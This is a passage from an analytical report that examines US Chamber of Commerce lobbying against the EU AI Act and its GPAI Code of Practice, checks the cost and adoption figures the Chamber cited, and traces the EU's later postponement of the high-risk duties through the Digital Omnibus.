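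The other appeal was a letter to President Trump from the Chamber and 13 other associations, including CCIA and the National Association of Manufacturers. According to Stieffatre's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*, they asked the administration to "assertively engage foreign governments to deter adoption of detrimental AI policies". They called the EU's AI rules "highly prescriptive" and feared that other countries would copy them. The associations did not mention the Code. They were vaguer than the Chamber about methods, calling for diplomatic and economic tools without saying whether these included tariffs.

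Six weeks later the US Mission to the EU objected to the Code in a letter to the Commission and several European governments. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) broke the news on 25 April in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. The letter is not public, and accounts of it differ. They wrote that the US government opposed adoption of the Code "in its current form", while Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* said Washington wanted the Code withdrawn. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, cited an unnamed source who said the letter called the Code excessively burdensome, criticised the wider Act and offered EU officials the help of American technology experts. That offer, and the passage Haeck quoted about improving the Code "to better enable AI innovation",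 suggest that Washington wanted changes.

### Did the Chamber prompt the American letter?

After the Chamber asked the US government to intervene, the government made one of the Chamber's main points in a letter: "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act." Haeck wrote that the letter echoed "many of the concerns already aired by U.S. tech executives or lobby groups".

But Google, Meta and CCIA were also saying that the Code went beyond the Act, so the overlap does not show that the Chamber in particular influenced the letter. There is more direct evidence of lobbying by Meta. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" in February and said Meta would make sure the administration understood its experience. That does not show who influenced the letter either. American officials had also raised some of the same concerns, including the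 burden on GPAI providers, in their October 2022 note.

Heather commended the letter in his testimony to a House subcommittee on 21 May. He said it echoed the Chamber's concerns about complexity, small companies, intellectual property and international alignment, but did not claim that the Chamber had prompted it. His footnote cites a news article about the letter.

He also asked the lawmakers to have the United States review European policies, discourage allies from copying them where warranted, and "be prepared to push back against discrimination" against American companies. He did not propose a bill or a specific penalty.

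One of Heather's complaints at the hearing was out of date. He warned against "applying high-risk requirements to all General-Purpose AI (GPAI) systems", in language close to the Chamber's letter of March 2023. The final Act, which the Council had approved exactly a year before the hearing, does not do this. The Chamber had made a similar mistake in its March 2025 submission, when it asked the EU to "avoid classifying General-Purpose AI as high-risk".

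### Who signed the Code

The European Commission announced 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories besides xAI and did not explain why the list was shorter.

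Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, so companies had a reason to sign even if they disliked the Code. Google said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began", but still worried about delays, copyright and the exposure of trade secrets. The Chamber made its criticisms before the final text appeared, so they do not show whether the changes satisfied it.

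No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories, so the American companies that signed have accepted commitments that their Chinese rivals have not. But signing was voluntary, and Chinese companies that put GPAI models on the EU market must still comply with the Act.

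## Why did the Chamber want the Act delayed, and do its figures hold up?

The Chamber argued that the Act should be delayed because the EU was not ready to apply it and because it was badly written. The Chamber was largely right about readiness. Its cost figures come from an EU study but are close to a worst case, and its comparison of AI use in Europe and America mixes different measures. The Act does place a heavy burden on American companies, mainly because they lead the market for large models. The EU later postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

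### The call to stop the clock

EU digital ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025. Poland, which then chaired the Council, raised the idea of "stopping the clock" on parts of the Act. In an article published that day, Helzer and Torres wrote that the Chamber "strongly supports the delay". They did not say how long it should last or which duties it should cover.

They also wrote that Poland would "formally propose" the mechanism, which was an overstatement. Poland's paper for the ministers, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the European Union, 2025), was an information item that collected ideas from interest groups "for further analysis". One of its many entries suggested postponing laws when "compliance tools like standards are not available", as the EU had done with its sustainability rules. AmCham EU and DOT Europe had attended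 a Polish roundtable on simplification in April.

Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, did promote the idea in the ministers' public session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. But he told Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, that any delay should depend on whether the standards and the Code of Practice were finished, a condition the Chamber's article did not set. He feared that an unconditional pause would let companies put off their own work on the standards.

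### Was the EU ready?

Helzer and Torres listed four gaps: the AI Office was not fully operational, national authorities were "underdeveloped", sector-specific guidance was still in draft, and the Code was late.

They were right about the national authorities. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the bodies that would enforce most of the Act. In May, Euronews found that the choice was still unclear in at least half of them, according to Dataconomy. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had announced no authority and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. Germany was among the states that missed the deadline, Kroet reported. By June 2026, only nine states had appointed both required kinds of authority, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that tracks the Act.

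The AI Office is harder to judge, because it was already running the work on the Code but Standerski said it needed more money. The European Commission had published guidelines on the bans and on the definition of AI in February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Commission did not publish draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk until May 2026. When the Chamber's article appeared, the Code was five weeks late and the GPAI duties were due to start in eight weeks.

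The Chamber left out the best argument for a delay, which was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume that its high-risk system complies with the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what the law means by terms such as an appropriate level of accuracy. *AI Act implementation timeline*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), notes that the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by 30 April 2025, but that journalists were reporting the work would run into 2026. The high-risk duties were to begin in August 2026. The late standards were a good reason to postpone those duties, but had no bearing on GPAI models.

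Helzer and Torres then argued that the problem "isn't just timing, it's substance". They called the Act vague about high-risk systems, documentation and GPAI. A delay would help with this only if regulators used the time to write guidance or legislators amended the text, and the article proposed no amendments. Helzer and Torres also wrote that the Act's demands were "already penalizing" developers and small businesses. At that point only the bans and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff applied. Some companies were no doubt spending money to prepare, but the article gave no figures.

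### What would compliance cost?

According to Helzer and Torres, the EU's "own impact assessment" showed that small firms developing high-risk systems could face €300,000–€400,000 in initial costs and €29,277 a year per system. Both figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners carried out in late 2020. The Commission drew on this study for its impact assessment but left out some of the costs. Haataja and Bryson had already warned in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021) that the two documents must be treated as separate sources.

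#### The €300,000–€400,000 figure

The nearest match in the study is an estimate of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company that has 100 employees, brings one product to market, and has no quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it designs and checks its products). An expert on health software at Philips based the numbers on the rules for medical devices. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at a workshop thought they were the most realistic available.

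The estimate is a total for the first year. It includes €71,400 for audits and oversight, which a company of this kind would pay again every year. That is well above the €29,277 given in the article, so the Chamber understated its case on recurring costs.

The study's formula treats some costs as fixed and scales the others with the number of staff, so it can also give the cost for a smaller company. A company with 50 employees that makes hiring software and has no quality system would have fixed costs of €167,100 at the low end. The variable costs for 100 employees are €97,300, so this company would pay half, or €48,650. Its total would be about €216,000 at the low end and about €319,000 at the high end.

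However, the formula includes fees for audits by an outside body. The Act lets a company that makes hiring software assess its own product instead. Without those fees, the range falls to about €156,000–€231,000.

| Company launching one high-risk product | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| 100 employees, no quality system, outside audits | €264,400–€401,450 |
| 50 employees, no quality system, outside audits | €216,000–€319,000 |
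| 50 employees, no quality system, self-assessment | €156,000–€231,000 |
| 50 employees, existing quality system, outside audits | €159,000–€202,000 |

The €400,000 figure had already caused a dispute in 2021, when the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, used it as the possible cost for a small business. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that a company would pay the full amount only if it had no quality system, but agreed that the costs were significant for small firms. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that such a company would be a "truly exceptional case", because most of those affected already had quality systems under product safety law. Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, answered that the Act would then favour established companies over new ones.

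Mueller had a point. The official's argument holds for makers of medical devices, but a start-up that sells hiring or exam software may never have needed a quality system. The final Act reduces the burden by letting companies scale the system to their size.

#### The €29,277 figure

This is the study's estimate of what it would cost an average firm each year to meet the Act's technical requirements for one average system, which costs €170,000 to develop. It assumes that the firm does none of the required work already. The estimate falls to €18,629 after accounting for what firms already do.

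The Commission's actual impact assessment, in the copy the Council of the European Union published, divides the same €29,277 into three parts. Suppliers of high-risk systems would pay €10,780 for data, documentation and information for users. Only companies that do not follow normal business practice would pay the €10,733 for accuracy and robustness. Customers would pay the remaining €7,764, for human oversight. After allowing for what companies do anyway, the Commission expected a supplier to pay €6,000–€7,000 per system, plus €3,000–€7,500 if an outside body had to review it. The supplier's basic cost in the document the Chamber cited is therefore less than a quarter of the Chamber's figure.

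The Commission's estimate may well be too low. It assumes a labour cost of €32 an hour, which most experts at the workshop considered unrealistic for AI specialists, and it leaves out the cost of building a quality system from scratch. Industry's more recent estimates are much higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, written from industry's side, cites a 2025 study in which the German AI Association put annual operating costs at €300,000.

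A small company starting from nothing could plausibly face a six-figure bill, which would be prohibitive for some. Helzer and Torres went further, concluding that the costs make compliance impossible for "many small businesses". But the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk, and most small companies would not be developing a high-risk one.

### Is Europe so far behind in using AI?

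Helzer and Torres wrote that only 13.5 percent of EU enterprises used AI in 2024, while 98 percent of American small businesses used at least one "AI-enabled tool". The European figure is correct. It comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and is the share of enterprises with at least ten employees that used AI technologies "to conduct their business", according to EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises*.

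The American figure of 98 percent, from the Chamber's own survey, measures something much broader. Many ordinary programs now contain some AI, so a business can use an "AI-enabled tool" without having decided to adopt AI. The wording matters a great deal, as the same article reports that only 40 percent of American small businesses used generative AI. The US Census Bureau asks a narrower question, whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and in February 2024 only about 5 percent said yes. That survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees, so it is not directly comparable with Eurostat's either. America may still be ahead, but comparing 98 percent with 13.5 percent does not reliably measure the gap.

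The European figure has also risen quickly, from 7.7 percent in 2021 (data.europa.eu) to 20 percent in 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025).

The Act is also unlikely to have caused the low figure for 2024, because none of its duties applied until February 2025. AI use in 2024 ranged from 3.1 percent of enterprises in Romania to 27.6 percent in Denmark, though both countries are under the same Act. Helzer and Torres named other causes, including limited access to capital and fragmented markets. They argued that the Act would add to these problems, which is possible, but the adoption figures are not evidence that it would.

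### Does the Act discriminate against American companies?

The Chamber bases its case on four features of the Act. The Act places special duties on the largest developers of general-purpose AI, which are mostly American. Foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. Compliance with another country's AI rules does not count as compliance with the Act. The maximum fines depend on worldwide turnover.

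There is good evidence for the claim about developers. Nagrath (2026) wrote *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* for ITIF, which technology companies help to fund. She reports that 12 developers have probably trained models above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Seven of the developers are American and one is European. She also cites data that American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic. She concludes that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the costs, though she does not estimate the total.

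As with the 2023 complaint about rules for the largest models, this is an uneven effect of a neutral rule. The threshold also applies to the European developer and the four from elsewhere. Nagrath writes that Chinese companies face "no comparable burden", but she attributes this to their small share of the European market. If they sold more there, they would have the same duties. In its impact assessment, the Commission wrote more generally that its criteria for high-risk systems apply "regardless of the origin of the AI system".

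Helzer and Torres went further and claimed that GPAI developers bear the Act's "heaviest compliance burdens". Yet the costs they quoted are for high-risk systems, and they gave none for GPAI.

The rule on representatives does treat foreign companies differently. It gives regulators someone within their jurisdiction who holds the company's documents and answers questions. Appointing a representative is a small expense for a company like Google or Microsoft but matters more to a small exporter. The complaint that the Act doesn't recognize foreign rules is weaker, because European companies cannot rely on those rules either. The Act also lets the EU accept testing bodies in countries with which it has an agreement.

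#### The Chamber's report on fines

In its June 2025 report *Arbitrary & Abusive*, the Chamber made its broadest accusation, that the EU uses fines to treat American companies abusively. The report, for which the law firm Steptoe did the legal research, covers ten years of EU competition decisions and the 20 largest data protection fines under the GDPR up to October 2024.

Twelve of the competition decisions fined companies a total of €12.98 billion for abusing a dominant position. American companies owed €12.42 billion of that, or 96 percent. Fines in 41 cartel cases, only one of which involved an American company, came to €9.56 billion. The Chamber considers this backwards because cartels do obvious harm, while the line between hard competition and abuse is often unclear. American companies also received 16 of the 20 largest GDPR fines, worth €4.37 billion.

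The €12.98 billion includes two fines, one against Qualcomm and one against Google, totaling about €2.49 billion, that EU judges had struck down, although the Google case was under further appeal. Without them, the total falls by almost a fifth, but the American share is still about 95 percent.

Such totals cannot establish discrimination. Only a dominant company can abuse a dominant position, and several of the dominant companies in digital markets are American. By choosing the 20 largest GDPR fines, the Chamber also selected for companies with very large turnovers. To show bias, it would have to compare American and European companies of similar size with similar offences. The Chamber has better evidence of bias in the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on large platforms. It quotes a leading member of the European Parliament who wanted to keep European companies out of that law's scope,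 but it offers no comparable quotation about the AI Act. EU officials reply that everyone who operates in Europe must obey its laws and that the fines do not discriminate.

The report's short passage on the AI Act is a prediction of trouble, because the EU had not yet fined anyone under the Act. Like Heather in Congress, the Chamber cited the 7 percent ceiling on fines, which applies only to prohibited practices. For GPAI providers, the companies the Chamber was most worried about, Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

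Even a 3 percent fine can be large. Nagrath puts Microsoft's revenue at $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, including $13 billion a year from its whole AI business. Its maximum fine for a GPAI breach would therefore be about $8.5 billion. The Chamber still wants the EU to stop basing fines on worldwide turnover and to tie them to actual harm in Europe. This would prevent a company's unrelated businesses from inflating its fine. But the largest companies could then treat a fine as a minor cost, and some of the Act's duties exist to prevent harm before it happens. The percentages are also upper limits, and regulators must consider how serious a breach was and whether it was intentional.

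### What the EU postponed

Support for a delay extended beyond the Chamber. CCIA Europe, the technology lobby, called for a pause while standards were missing, and Stieffatre's *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation* reported that the idea was gaining support in Poland, the Czech Republic and Germany. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he was "very open" to longer deadlines because the standards were late, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025). MLex's *Delay EU AI Act's penalty regime by six or 12 months* reported that Poland also proposed postponing only the penalties for high-risk systems, by six or 12 months.

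Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said at the June meeting that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act", according to the CADE Project's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays* (2025). Bertuzzi understood that the Commission was discussing a delay only for high-risk systems.

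The Commission proposed that delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and linked the new dates to the missing standards, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect in July.

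| Duties | Original start | Start under the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in already regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

GPAI providers got no extra time, and the August 2027 deadline for older models did not change. The AI Office gained sole power to supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model or on one from elsewhere in the same corporate group. The EU also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

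Some changes addressed the complaints about cost. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover can now use the simplified documentation previously reserved for smaller firms. The duty to ensure that staff understand AI became a duty to support their learning. The Future of Privacy Forum concluded that the Act's core obligations had not changed.

After calling for a delay, the Chamber kept campaigning against fines. When the EU fined Google $3.45 billion under competition law in September 2025, Heather (2025) urged the US government to demand a formal consultation with the EU over every fine on an American company, but he did not mention the AI Act.

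The Chamber took a milder tone in a joint statement with BusinessEurope, the main European employers' lobby, on 22 July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope, 2026). They welcomed a new US–EU Technology Dialogue as a place to discuss "AI governance", among other subjects. They asked both governments for simpler regulation and, where possible, mutual recognition of standards, but did not name the AI Act.
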